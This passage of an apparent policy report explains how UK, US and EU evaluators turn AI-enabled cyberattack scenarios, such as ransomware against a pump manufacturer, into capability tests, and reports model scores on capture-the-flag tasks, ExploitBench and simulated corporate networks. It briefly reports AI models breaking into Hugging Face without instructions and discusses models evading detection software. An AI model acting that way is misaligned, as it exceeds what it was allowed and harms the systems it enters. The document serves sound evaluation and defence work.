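| Zero-days in widely used software | Named | Vulnerability discovery in general | Vulnerability discovery in general | Vulnerability research in general |
| Deception of staff | Named | Partly, under manipulation | Not named | Under criminal misuse |

In mass cybercrime, criminals repeat the hospital attack against any organisation that might pay. A model does the slow preparation for each victim or carries out more of the attack unsupervised. The harm is the total of the ransoms, lost business and interrupted services, so no single attack has to be exceptional. The U.S. AI Safety Institute considers scale especially important in this field. An attacker who has automated a digital task can expand it without waiting for people to do anything in the physical world.

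Almost any kind of attacker may want to break into a company's internal system of staff computers, servers and accounts. In this scenario, the model moves from the first compromised machine to the valuable ones without setting off the defences. The harm depends on what the intruder does next, which may be why the documents treat intrusion mainly as something to test. AISI's agenda includes plans for cyber ranges that simulate the networks of large organisations. The American institute also recommends simulated networks and warns that models acting as agents might eventually carry out whole attack chains by themselves.

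A state might disrupt critical infrastructure to sabotage a rival, though a criminal gang can do so too. The targets include power, water and transport systems, many of which depend on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. A model might help attackers who know office networks well but have never worked with such equipment. These attacks can interrupt services, injure people or kill them. AISI also plans cyber ranges for operational technology.

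Mass cybercrime and attacks on infrastructure can overlap. The British and American governments both count health care as critical infrastructure, so a ransomware attack on a hospital fits both scenarios. An evaluator who added separate harm estimates for the two scenarios could count that attack twice.

NIST lists espionage as a goal of geopolitically motivated attackers and intellectual property theft as a goal of criminals, though states steal commercial secrets too. The targets are governments and companies with valuable information, which lose secrets rather than services and may never discover the theft. A model could help an intruder stay hidden for months or sort through the stolen data.

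The European and British texts treat this kind of theft mainly as a danger to AI developers. The Code includes industrial espionage in its definition of "insider threats", which are people or AI systems that already have access to an organisation's sensitive resources. AISI's agenda for autonomous systems includes tests of whether an AI system could itself break into a developer's infrastructure and copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Neither text names the theft of a drug company's research, for example, as a cyber scenario.

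No text specifies who would use self-spreading malware or explains how a model would help. A state could release a worm as a weapon, and a criminal could use one to spread ransomware. The likely targets are all the machines that share a flaw, and the model might find the flaw or write the code that spreads. The Code does not name worms, but its general description of systemic risks fits them well. It lists features that add to a risk, including harm that outpaces countermeasures, harm that sets off chain reactions, and damage by a few actors that is out of proportion to their number. A European evaluator would therefore have good reason to include worms.

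Zero-days in widely used software are the scenario with the broadest support, since all four texts mention the skill it requires. The likely actors are states, well-resourced criminals and the sellers who supply them. The targets are products many organisations depend on, such as operating systems, firewalls and login services. A model would find the flaw and write the exploit, and the harm could reach every organisation that uses the product.

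All four texts name vulnerability discovery, but only NIST's appendix connects it to particular attackers. The other three don't specify who would use it or for what. Vulnerability discovery is also the capability with the most obvious defensive use, since a software maker has to find a flaw before it can fix it. An evaluator therefore can't tell from those three texts whether a result is dangerous or welcome.

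Attackers usually deceive staff as the first step in another attack. A criminal or spy targets someone who has a password or can approve a payment. The model researches the person, writes the message or imitates a colleague's voice, and the attacker gets money or a way into the network. NIST treats this as part of a cyber operation in its appendix. AISI places impersonation in scams under criminal misuse, a separate programme it runs with the Home Office and law enforcement.

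The European Code's entry on "harmful manipulation" concerns attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so it would not cover a message that tricks a clerk in a hospital's billing office. The cyber entry could cover that message if the deception led to a large attack. However, the AI Office has put cyber offence and harmful manipulation into separate lots of its tender. Unless the contractors coordinate, each could reasonably assume that the other will test such messages.

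### How large must an attack be?

None of the texts specifies a minimum number of victims, financial loss or length of disruption for an attack to count as serious enough. Suppose a gang uses a model to shut down one hospital for nine days. The attack hits only one organization, so it is hard to call "large-scale". If the gang got in through a well-known flaw, the attack wasn't sophisticated either. But a hospital is arguably a critical system, and patients could die. Two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the European entry covers this case.

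The word "significantly" is similarly unclear. If a model enabled 50 more people to attack hospitals, that increase might be significant in a country with 20 such attackers but trivial in one with 5,000. Under the Code, each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so companies can differ on what counts as significant.

The Code's glossary defines "non-state external threats" as groups roughly comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Such a group has major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. Providers use this definition to plan how to protect their own models from theft. The Code's cyber offence entry contains no comparable figures, but evaluators could adapt the definition by asking, for instance, whether a model lets one person do the work of those ten.

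A threshold can also depend on how a model compares with earlier models. Executive Order 14409 refers only to "advanced cyber capabilities" and leaves the threshold to officials. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the framework should apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to "incremental version numbers of existing models". This would spare developers a review of every minor update, but even a slightly better model could remove the obstacle that had kept a criminal gang from breaking into hospital networks.

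Lawyers have tried to make the American wording more specific. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) gives automated hacking and "sophisticated system-control tactics" as examples of the relevant capabilities, but these are techniques and don't identify an attacker or victim. CAISI was no more specific in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides that describes its national-security evaluations as covering cyber, chemical and biological capabilities.

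Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued that CAISI must publish what it tests for as well as whom it tests with. "Capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them," he wrote in a post that Cybersecurity Dive quoted. AISI doesn't publish all its methods and research objectives because it considers its work too sensitive, but its agenda names some of its scenarios.

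None of the four cyber passages names the supply-chain attack, in which an intruder compromises a software supplier to reach its customers. Russian intelligence used this method to get into American government agencies in the SolarWinds operation, which was discovered in 2020. An evaluator could classify such an attack as espionage or an attack on critical systems, but the model would have to alter trusted software without the supplier noticing, and a test of breaking into a network would not measure that skill.

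The cyber passages also describe attacks that a person intends. The European entry refers to "malicious actors", and the British one to AI systems that people use for malicious activity. But no malicious person was involved when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without instructions. That incident fits more naturally under "loss of control" in the Code, and AISI would place it under autonomous systems. The evaluators responsible for it may therefore not be the ones who test hacking skills, although the models needed those skills to get in.

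## How is a scenario turned into capabilities that can be measured?

Evaluators can't test a model on a whole scenario such as "mass cybercrime". They first have to turn it into tasks at which a model can succeed or fail, which takes five steps:

1. Divide the attack into stages.
2. Find the stages that hold the chosen attacker back.
3. Decide which of those bottlenecks a model could relieve.
4. Choose a real task to stand for each one.
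5. Fix the test conditions and the pass mark.

No government appears to have published a cyber scenario worked through all five steps. The American draft guidelines on misuse come closest, with four questions for designing a test. The clearest published method is from Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team went from records of real attacks to a set of 50 challenges and a score.

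In an invented example, a gang of five wants to extort a pump manufacturer with 400 employees in the same way as the gang that attacked the hospital. The five rent their ransomware and plan to get in through an internet-facing server.

### Dividing the attack into stages

Security staff already have standard lists of the stages of an attack. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain has seven, from reconnaissance (gathering information) to "actions on objectives", such as stealing or encrypting data. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour in real incidents, lists methods for each of 14 "tactics", which are attackers' goals, such as getting into a network or moving between machines.

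*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses ATT&CK to model nine scenarios, including ransomware attacks on a small company and on a large one. It includes a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. For example, a ransomware gang that can't get beyond the first machine has little to ransom, so the model includes movement through the network. An attack hardly begins without gathering information, so the paper sometimes treats that stage as certain to succeed and counts failures there as attacks that never started.

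They also record how the methods within a stage combine. Suppose the gang could get into the firm by exploiting a flaw in the server, tricking an employee, or using a stolen password, and each method has a 20% chance of working. If the gang can try all three, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, it gets in 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). If it can try only one, it gets in 20% of the time.

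If a model raises the chance of exploiting the flaw to 60%, the gang that can try everything gets in 74% of the time, about one and a half times as often as before. The gang with a single try gets in three times as often. An evaluator who ignored the alternatives would overestimate how much the model helps the first gang.

### Finding the bottlenecks

Rodriguez and colleagues propose assessing each stage by the time, labour and specialised knowledge it requires, and by how difficult it is to repeat against many targets.

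Spreading through the network is probably this gang's bottleneck. It takes up most of the skilled members' time, and every company's network is different, so the gang can't simply repeat what worked last time. Answering the victim's messages takes little skill and would limit the gang only if it were extorting many firms at once.

Bottlenecks also shift from one stage of an attack to another. In the ten-day intrusion described earlier, the gang spends six days moving through the network. If a model did that work instantly, each intrusion would take four days, and the gang could attack at most two and a half times as many firms. Some other stage would then be the bottleneck, so an evaluator who kept testing movement through networks would no longer be measuring what limits the gang.

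The choice of bottleneck currently depends heavily on expert judgement because there is little evidence to guide it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists bottleneck analysis among the foundations that researchers still have to build. Information about past operations is scattered across incident reports, case studies and commercial intelligence, which describe attacks in ways that are hard to compare.

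The third step is to ask what a model could change. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that attackers already automate parts of their work with ordinary software, so evaluators should look for the work those tools can't do. Some obstacles have little to do with skill or labour. A model can advise the gang on moving the ransom money, but the gang still needs accounts and people willing to handle it.

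AI developers have a general list of bottlenecks. All members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have published frameworks that identify advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum suggests checking whether a model does five things significantly better than other available resources:

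- help plan an attack;
- discover a zero-day;
- develop complex malware;
- widen an intruder's access within a system;
- carry out a whole attack on a hardened target.

The list is a reasonable start, but it isn't specific to any one attacker. The gang in the example isn't held back by a lack of new malware. It isn't held back by a lack of zero-days either, because it can look for firms that haven't fixed publicly known flaws.

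### NIST's four design questions

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's cyber appendix has four questions that help turn a bottleneck into a test.

Evaluators first have to decide which real tasks correspond to the scenario. "Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities" covers everything from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a poorly built website, to flaws in operating systems, firewalls and login services. For the pump manufacturer, a suitable task would be to exploit a recently announced flaw in the kind of server the firm uses. A beginner's website puzzle would be too easy, and finding a new flaw in an operating system would be harder than the gang's attack requires. Skill with one kind of flaw is also weak evidence of skill with another, since a model that finds errors in how programs handle memory may be poor at finding design mistakes in a login system.

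The second question is how the attacker would use the model. The model might advise a person, act alone, or do something in between. To test advice, evaluators can run a controlled trial in which one group works with the model and another with ordinary tools. To test a model acting alone, they can have it attack a simulated network and score the result automatically. The simulated attack is much easier to repeat, but a model that fails at it may still save a skilled group of attackers several days. A controlled trial would detect that benefit, although evaluators still lack settled methods for separating the model's contribution from the operator's.

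Third, evaluators have to decide how well the model must perform. They can define success directly, such as producing a working exploit, or compare the model with people, for example by testing whether its deceptive emails are more persuasive than an expert's.

The last question is which defences the model would face. The pump manufacturer might have an email filter, security software on every computer, and an outside company that watches for alarms. A test with all of these switched off would measure an attack on a less protected firm than the one in the scenario. The institute also wants evaluators to consider how well a model adapts to defences and how defenders might respond.

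The answers determine most of the test conditions, but the computing budget matters too, because a model often does better with more time or more attempts. If the gang expects a ransom of $200,000, it could easily justify spending $2,000 on computing for one attack. A test that stopped at $20 would underestimate what the model could do for the gang.

### Why the required reliability varies

How reliable a model must be at each stage depends on what a failure costs.

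The gang can build a private copy of the pump manufacturer's server and try an exploit against it as often as it likes without the firm noticing the failures. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give the gang an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the model repeats the same mistake, the attempts are not independent and trying again helps little.

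On the firm's own network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* of alerting someone who ends the attack. If the gang keeps trying until it succeeds or someone stops it, its chance of success is

*p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*))

If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding (*p*) and each failure has a 50% chance of raising an alarm (*d*), the gang succeeds only 18% of the time, however many times it is willing to try. At the same *d*, a model with *p* at 90% would succeed 95% of the time. If failures never raise an alarm (*d* is zero), the gang eventually succeeds as long as *p* is above zero.

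Errors can also waste the gang's time without alerting anyone. When a model reports possible flaws in software, a person may have to check each report. If one report in 20 is right and each takes two hours to check, the gang spends 40 hours checking for every real flaw it finds, and might do better without the model.

### The ransomware attack as a set of tests

The table illustrates all five steps for the pump manufacturer, using invented pass marks. Real evaluators would need experts and evidence from incidents to defend each number.

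| Stage | Present bottleneck | Capability to measure | Stand-in task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Minor: the gang finds most of it in public sources | Identifying the firm's exposed systems and key staff | Profile an invented company from prepared documents | As complete as an expert's profile, in a tenth of the time |
| Getting in | Skill: few members can write exploits | Exploiting a recently announced flaw | Attack private copies of real server software | 1 success in 10 attempts, within the gang's budget |
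| Gaining wider access rights | Skill and time | Finding weaknesses that give an administrator's rights | Take control of a test machine with a planted weakness | 5 in 10 |
| Spreading through the network | Most of the skilled members' time, with a risk of detection | Planning and carrying out movement between machines | Reach a chosen server on a monitored cyber range | 7 in 10, without an alarm that would bring a response |
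| Copying data out | Time to sort the files, with a risk of detection | Recognising valuable files and removing them unnoticed | Retrieve planted files from the same range | Most of the planted files in 7 runs out of 10 |
| Encrypting the computers | Minor: the gang rents the software, but must act before defenders do | Completing encryption despite security software | Encrypt dummy files on a monitored test machine | 9 in 10, because the gang gets one chance |
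| Extorting payment | Negotiators' time | Keeping up pressure over several days | Role-play with professional negotiators | No accepted measure |

The pass mark for getting in is low because the gang can practise on its own copy of the server. Later stages have higher pass marks because they take place on a monitored network.

A model that passed only the fourth row might let this gang attack many more firms, because the gang's members can already do most of the work. An evaluator concerned about novices should instead require success on every row, and should probably test the model with real novices.

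### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger from advanced models is a sudden fall in the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or beyond an attacker's skill. To track this, they propose following the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by following the price of a fixed basket of goods. They would update the basket as attackers changed their methods.

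The basket of attacks draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. It also draws on incident databases, security companies' reports and interviews with experts. An attack qualified if it was common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI.

This is better evidence than most threat scenarios have, but it covers some attackers better than others. The misuse records come from Google's monitoring of how known hacking groups used its Gemini model. These were mostly what security firms call advanced persistent threats, groups that usually work for states. A criminal gang like the one in the example may want different help, and the records omit any group that Google failed to identify.

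The researchers announce seven representative attack chains but describe only six:

- phishing, or deceptive messages;
- malware, which includes ransomware and worms;
- denial of service, which floods a website or network until it stops working;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties;
- SQL injection;
- zero-day attacks.

The seventh category, according to Murray and colleagues, is cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a website that other people visit. They object that these categories don't cover a full sequence of events, since phishing, for example, is usually one step in a longer attack. Their criticism applies to the ransomware example, which could start with SQL injection or phishing and end with malware. They therefore worked with security experts to write out fuller attacks.

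The bottleneck analysis lists hurdles for each type of attack. For a zero-day attack, the hurdles are discovering the flaw, writing a reliable exploit, using it before a fix appears, keeping it secret and choosing the right targets. For malware, they include avoiding detection and surviving a reboot. The descriptions are useful, but Rodriguez and colleagues don't estimate how many hours or dollars each stage requires, so a reader can't tell which hurdle matters most.

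The team then worked with outside organisations to build 50 challenges (32 distinct challenges and 18 variants), each covering at least one bottleneck. They wrote new ones because a model may have been trained on published exercises and their solutions. Some challenges require the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single service or machine. Others require it to do something without setting off detection software. The rest give it a goal on a simulated network with several machines.

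All 50 challenges are capture-the-flag tasks. The model received a goal, a description of the environment and a tool for running commands, and could run up to 30 commands to find a hidden string. Experts sorted the challenges into four difficulty levels. "Strawman" challenges check only that the model can follow simple instructions. Easy ones should be manageable for a practitioner with limited experience, medium ones take several steps, and hard ones can be difficult for an experienced professional. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also groups cyber tasks into four difficulty categories, from novice to expert.

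### The scores, then and later

The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, which solved 12 of the 50 challenges at least once and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16%. They concluded that it could not carry out a whole attack or help much with a high-impact one.

That score is now out of date. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its next generation of models, gives results for a "key skills benchmark" with groups the same size as the framework's easy, medium and hard groups. It is probably the same set, though the number of attempts and other conditions may have changed.

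| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved by Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental | Solved by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 2 | 2 | Not reported |
| Easy | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 | 14 |
| Hard | 12 | 0 | 6 |

Without the two simplest, the total rose from 10 of 48 to 27 of 48 within months, and the models that governments tested in 2026 are even more capable.

Google's framework calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a critical capability level. Google also sets a lower "alert threshold", chosen so that a model below it is unlikely to reach the critical level before the next regular test. This is sensible when models improve quickly. A later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level, according to Google's model card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that comments on AI companies' documents.

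Gemini 2.0's results are old but still useful for designing tests. The model did best on operational security, which means avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible. It solved 40% of those challenges, compared with 30% for malware development, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that evaluators have paid too little attention to evasion, and they are probably right.

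But the 40% doesn't show that the model was good at hiding. The researchers suggest that evasion tasks were easier because they didn't need a long run of perfectly typed commands. The model encrypted a large file system undetected in 44% of attempts when it could see how the detection worked, and in 10% when it couldn't. For a similar task, searching a large file system, the figures were 50% and 5%. In the ransomware table, the choice of whether to show the model how detection works would alone decide how close it came to passing the encryption row. The right choice depends on whether the gang knows what security software the pump manufacturer runs.

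A smaller problem is that the paper includes one hard challenge in its table of successes, which the model solved in 10% of attempts, but counts no hard challenge as solved in its totals.

A more serious gap is that the method was meant to measure cost, but the published results measure only success. The plan was to combine time saved, success rates and other measures into a "cost differential score" across the basket, but the results consist of solve rates and a chart of where costs might fall. To find out whether a model turns six days of work into three, evaluators would also need to time people doing the same tasks with and without it.

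### Putting the stages back together

Results for separate stages can give a poor estimate of how likely a whole attack is to succeed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates one type of attacker's chance of completing an attack in two ways. Multiplying the estimated chances for each stage gives 8.4%. Evidence from a cyber range, where a model attempts the whole attack, gives 60% for models at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The paper uses the higher figure in its main calculations and leaves the sevenfold difference as an open question.

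Small disagreements about each stage can produce such a gap. In a six-stage attack, an average success rate of 66% per stage gives about 8% overall, while 92% gives about 61%. The stages also affect one another. Murray and colleagues point out that an intruder who has found one way to move between machines can often reuse it, which makes later moves more likely to succeed. And the two estimates may assume different targets, since a range can be easier to attack than the networks experts have in mind.

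Whole-attack tests avoid multiplying across stages, but they don't replace tests of single stages. If a model fails on a cyber range, the result may not show whether it could have helped a gang with the one stage holding the gang back. The Frontier Model Forum recommends relying on several kinds of evidence because one evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Some developers go directly from a scenario to a measurable capability. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared companies' frameworks and found that Meta, unusually, starts from a harmful outcome. One of its scenarios is an automated ransom attack on a company whose network is fully patched and well protected. The capability Meta names for that attack is completing complex capture-the-flag challenges as reliably as a professional.

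Starting from the outcome is a good idea, but solving capture-the-flag tasks at a professional level is a weak stand-in for it. Many of these tasks involve a single unmonitored machine, so a model could pass without having to cross a network, choose which files to steal or avoid setting off an alarm. Still, most companies do less. Jackson and colleagues found that companies' thresholds usually are not based on a specific threat model, and that governments' thresholds are vague.

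### What resists translation

Deceiving people is one of three parts of the ransomware attack that are especially hard to turn into tests. A program can check whether an exploit works, but testing whether a message fools people requires human participants, who may be more suspicious than usual if they know they are in an experiment. An evaluator also needs many of them, roughly 700 in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share who fall for a message.

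The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that automated tests of social engineering, or deceiving employees, are less mature than others. Murray and colleagues faced the same problem. They considered two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept only Cybench and BountyBench, which both consist of technical tasks. They then had to use those scores to estimate how much models help with social engineering. A model's success at finding software flaws is poor evidence of how well it can impersonate a supplier by phone, and Murray and colleagues count this as a limitation.

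Staying undetected is also difficult to test, because the result depends on the defender as well as the model. Evaluators can install detection software and count its alarms, but the score applies only to that product with those settings. A real alarm also matters only if somebody acts on it, and the pump manufacturer might ignore a warning at 3 a.m. that it would act on at noon. Testing that response requires human defenders, who cost money and get better with practice, so later models would face a harder test than earlier ones.

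The third capability is running an operation for weeks. Gemini 2.0 had 30 commands per challenge, while a long intrusion may take thousands. Rodriguez and colleagues saw the model make simple typing errors, which were more likely to ruin longer tasks. If an operation needs 200 steps and any mistake is fatal, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only 13% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes 82% of the time. Most mistakes aren't fatal, though, so evaluators need to measure how well a model notices its errors and recovers from them.

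The target also changes during a long operation. Employees reset passwords, administrators install updates, and a server the intruder was relying on may disappear. A simulated network usually stays the same unless someone programs it to change. The American framework also allows a maximum of 30 days, so evaluators could run a two-week test only twice and would have one chance to correct a mistake in the first run.

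## Which tests do government evaluators run, and what have models scored?

Most public results cover the parts of an attack that a computer can score automatically, such as solving a puzzle, producing a working exploit or taking over a simulated network. AISI has published the most results, CAISI has published fewer, and the EU AI Office appears to have published none while its contractors work on its tests. Models have improved on every kind of test, and several tests are now too easy to show how good the best models are.

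### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task measures a single skill, so it represents at most one stage of a scenario. AISI's suite of 96 of these "narrow" tasks covers finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). The gang attacking the pump manufacturer might need some of these skills to get into the server.

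AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. It compares new models with old ones on a subset of 70 tasks, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks down as follows.

| Level | Who could typically solve the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
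| Apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

A model gets five attempts at each task, and AISI averages the success rates. The expert level has only eight tasks, so a model that solves one more of them on all five attempts scores 12.5 percentage points higher.

In 2023 the best models could barely complete cyber tasks that require a year of experience. AISI reported that they solved just over 10% of apprentice tasks by early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. A model first completed an expert task in 2025. These figures don't all use exactly the same scale, because apprentices have less than a year's experience in the 2025 report and one to three years in the newer one.

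Progress was faster in 2026. Every leading model had been solving all the basic tasks since February at the latest, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI also has a more advanced set, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates on its expert tasks:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.5: 71.4%
- Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview: 68.6%
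- OpenAI's GPT-5.4: 52.4%
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7: 48.6%

The gap between the top two is within the margin of error. The gap between those two and the others is much larger.

A high score on expert tasks is weak evidence that a model helps novices, because in these tests the model works alone, with a clear goal and a target set up for it.

The most detailed public breakdown by skill for newer models comes from Irregular, a private evaluator. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on single challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored 100% on attacks against simulated networks, up from 94%, and 52% on evasion, up from 51%. In Google DeepMind's early tests, Gemini 2.0 did best on avoiding detection and worst on exploiting flaws. Irregular and DeepMind used different challenges, so the percentages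 aren't comparable, but the order of the skills has reversed. Evasion now looks like one of the harder skills for a leading model, and governments have published very little about it.

### Time horizons

Percentage scores stop being informative once a model solves nearly every task. A time horizon uses the same tasks but expresses the result as a length of work, which makes progress over several years easier to follow. It is closest to what NIST calls automation, since it indicates how much skilled labour a model can do unsupervised, but it doesn't represent any one scenario.

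To compute it, AISI first gives each task a human completion time. It has timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Then it runs the model on every task and works out how success falls as tasks get longer. The method comes from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR fits a curve that can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

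Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time *t*, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 80% gives a length of *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*). Requiring 80% success instead of 50% can therefore make the same model look much less capable. If *k* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of an hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

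AISI now reports an 80% time horizon, which is how long a task can take an expert before AISI expects a model's success rate to fall below 80%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes on tasks that resemble those in the suite. AISI limits the model to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task.

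AISI estimates the trend by fitting an exponential curve to the most capable model at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate (a factor of about 2.8) and to a little over an hour and a half at the faster one (about 5.9).

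The two estimates may not cover the same period. AISI's 2025 chart starts in early 2023, when horizons at 50% reliability were under ten minutes, while the February trend starts in late 2024, when developers began releasing "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from dropping the slower early years. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's separate data on software tasks.

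Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. If a model never fails, the fitted curve can't show the limit of its ability, because a horizon of 15 hours fits the results about as well as one of 150.

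AISI keeps the token limit partly because success rates without it are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But the limit also makes the strongest models' horizons depend partly on how efficiently they use tokens. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do, and in its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many.

### Exploits for real software

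ExploitBench is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks. Each task is built on a vulnerability found since 2023 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages.

The test supplies the flaw, so it covers only half of the scenario in which an attacker uses a zero-day in widely used software. It more closely matches the scenario in which a gang exploits newly announced flaws.

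The benchmark gives credit for partial progress towards a working exploit. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it grades 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to "arbitrary code execution" (making the target run whatever the attacker wants).

AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model in June.

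Kimi K3's 32% score reflects partial progress toward exploits. NIST reported that the model achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. That difference would matter far more than the headline score to a criminal who needs a finished exploit. Partial progress is still useful to a skilled exploit writer, who could take over where the model stopped.

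For this comparison, the evaluators tested the American closed models with safeguards switched off. The public can use these models only through the developer's own service, where safeguards are on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so an ordinary criminal can use all of its capabilities. To use a stronger closed model in the same way, the criminal would first have to get past its safeguards.

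CAISI also combines results from several benchmarks into one cyber score. It adapts Item Response Theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together, so that examiners can compare candidates who took different tests. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time with 400 more points. Kimi K3's score is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

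CAISI's other public cyber findings are also mostly about Chinese models. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time, though behind the leading American ones. CAISI called it "only a modest improvement" on the earlier DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematical reasoning. American models serve mainly as points of comparison in these findings. CAISI has published cyber results from only a small part of its 40 or more evaluations.

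### Two simulated networks

"The Last Ones", one of AISI's cyber ranges, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, much like a ransomware gang that has bought access from a broker. The range represents intrusion into a company network. It also represents part of mass cybercrime, because intrusion is central to most ransomware attacks.

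"Cooling Tower" has seven steps and simulates an industrial control system. It is the closest thing AISI has to a public test of attacks on critical infrastructure.

AISI counts how many attempts finish a range and how many steps the model completes on average. On the range called The Last Ones, it also marks nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, so every model in AISI's earlier runs has zero completed attempts on it.

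| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0 of 10, with at most 10 million tokens | Not completed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 of 5 with the full 100 million tokens | Not completed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | Completed for the first time | Not completed |
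| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in a later report | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Fewer steps than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No public count |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 steps on average | No public count |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1 of 10; 17 steps on average | No public count |

Four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones by July. The best two, which the joint assessment doesn't identify, finished it in 6 out of 10 attempts and 7 out of 10 attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

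Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together. If a model succeeds three times in ten, its true success rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%, so GPT-5.5's change from 2 successes to 3 is no evidence that it improved. The overall trend is much clearer, since no model had finished the range before April and at least five had by the end of July.

The first version of Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, though AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking operational technology. A version saved later in development finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator who had tested only the earlier version before release would have underestimated the model, even with a sound test. American evaluators, who may have a model for up to 30 days under the June order, face the same risk if the developer keeps training it during that time.

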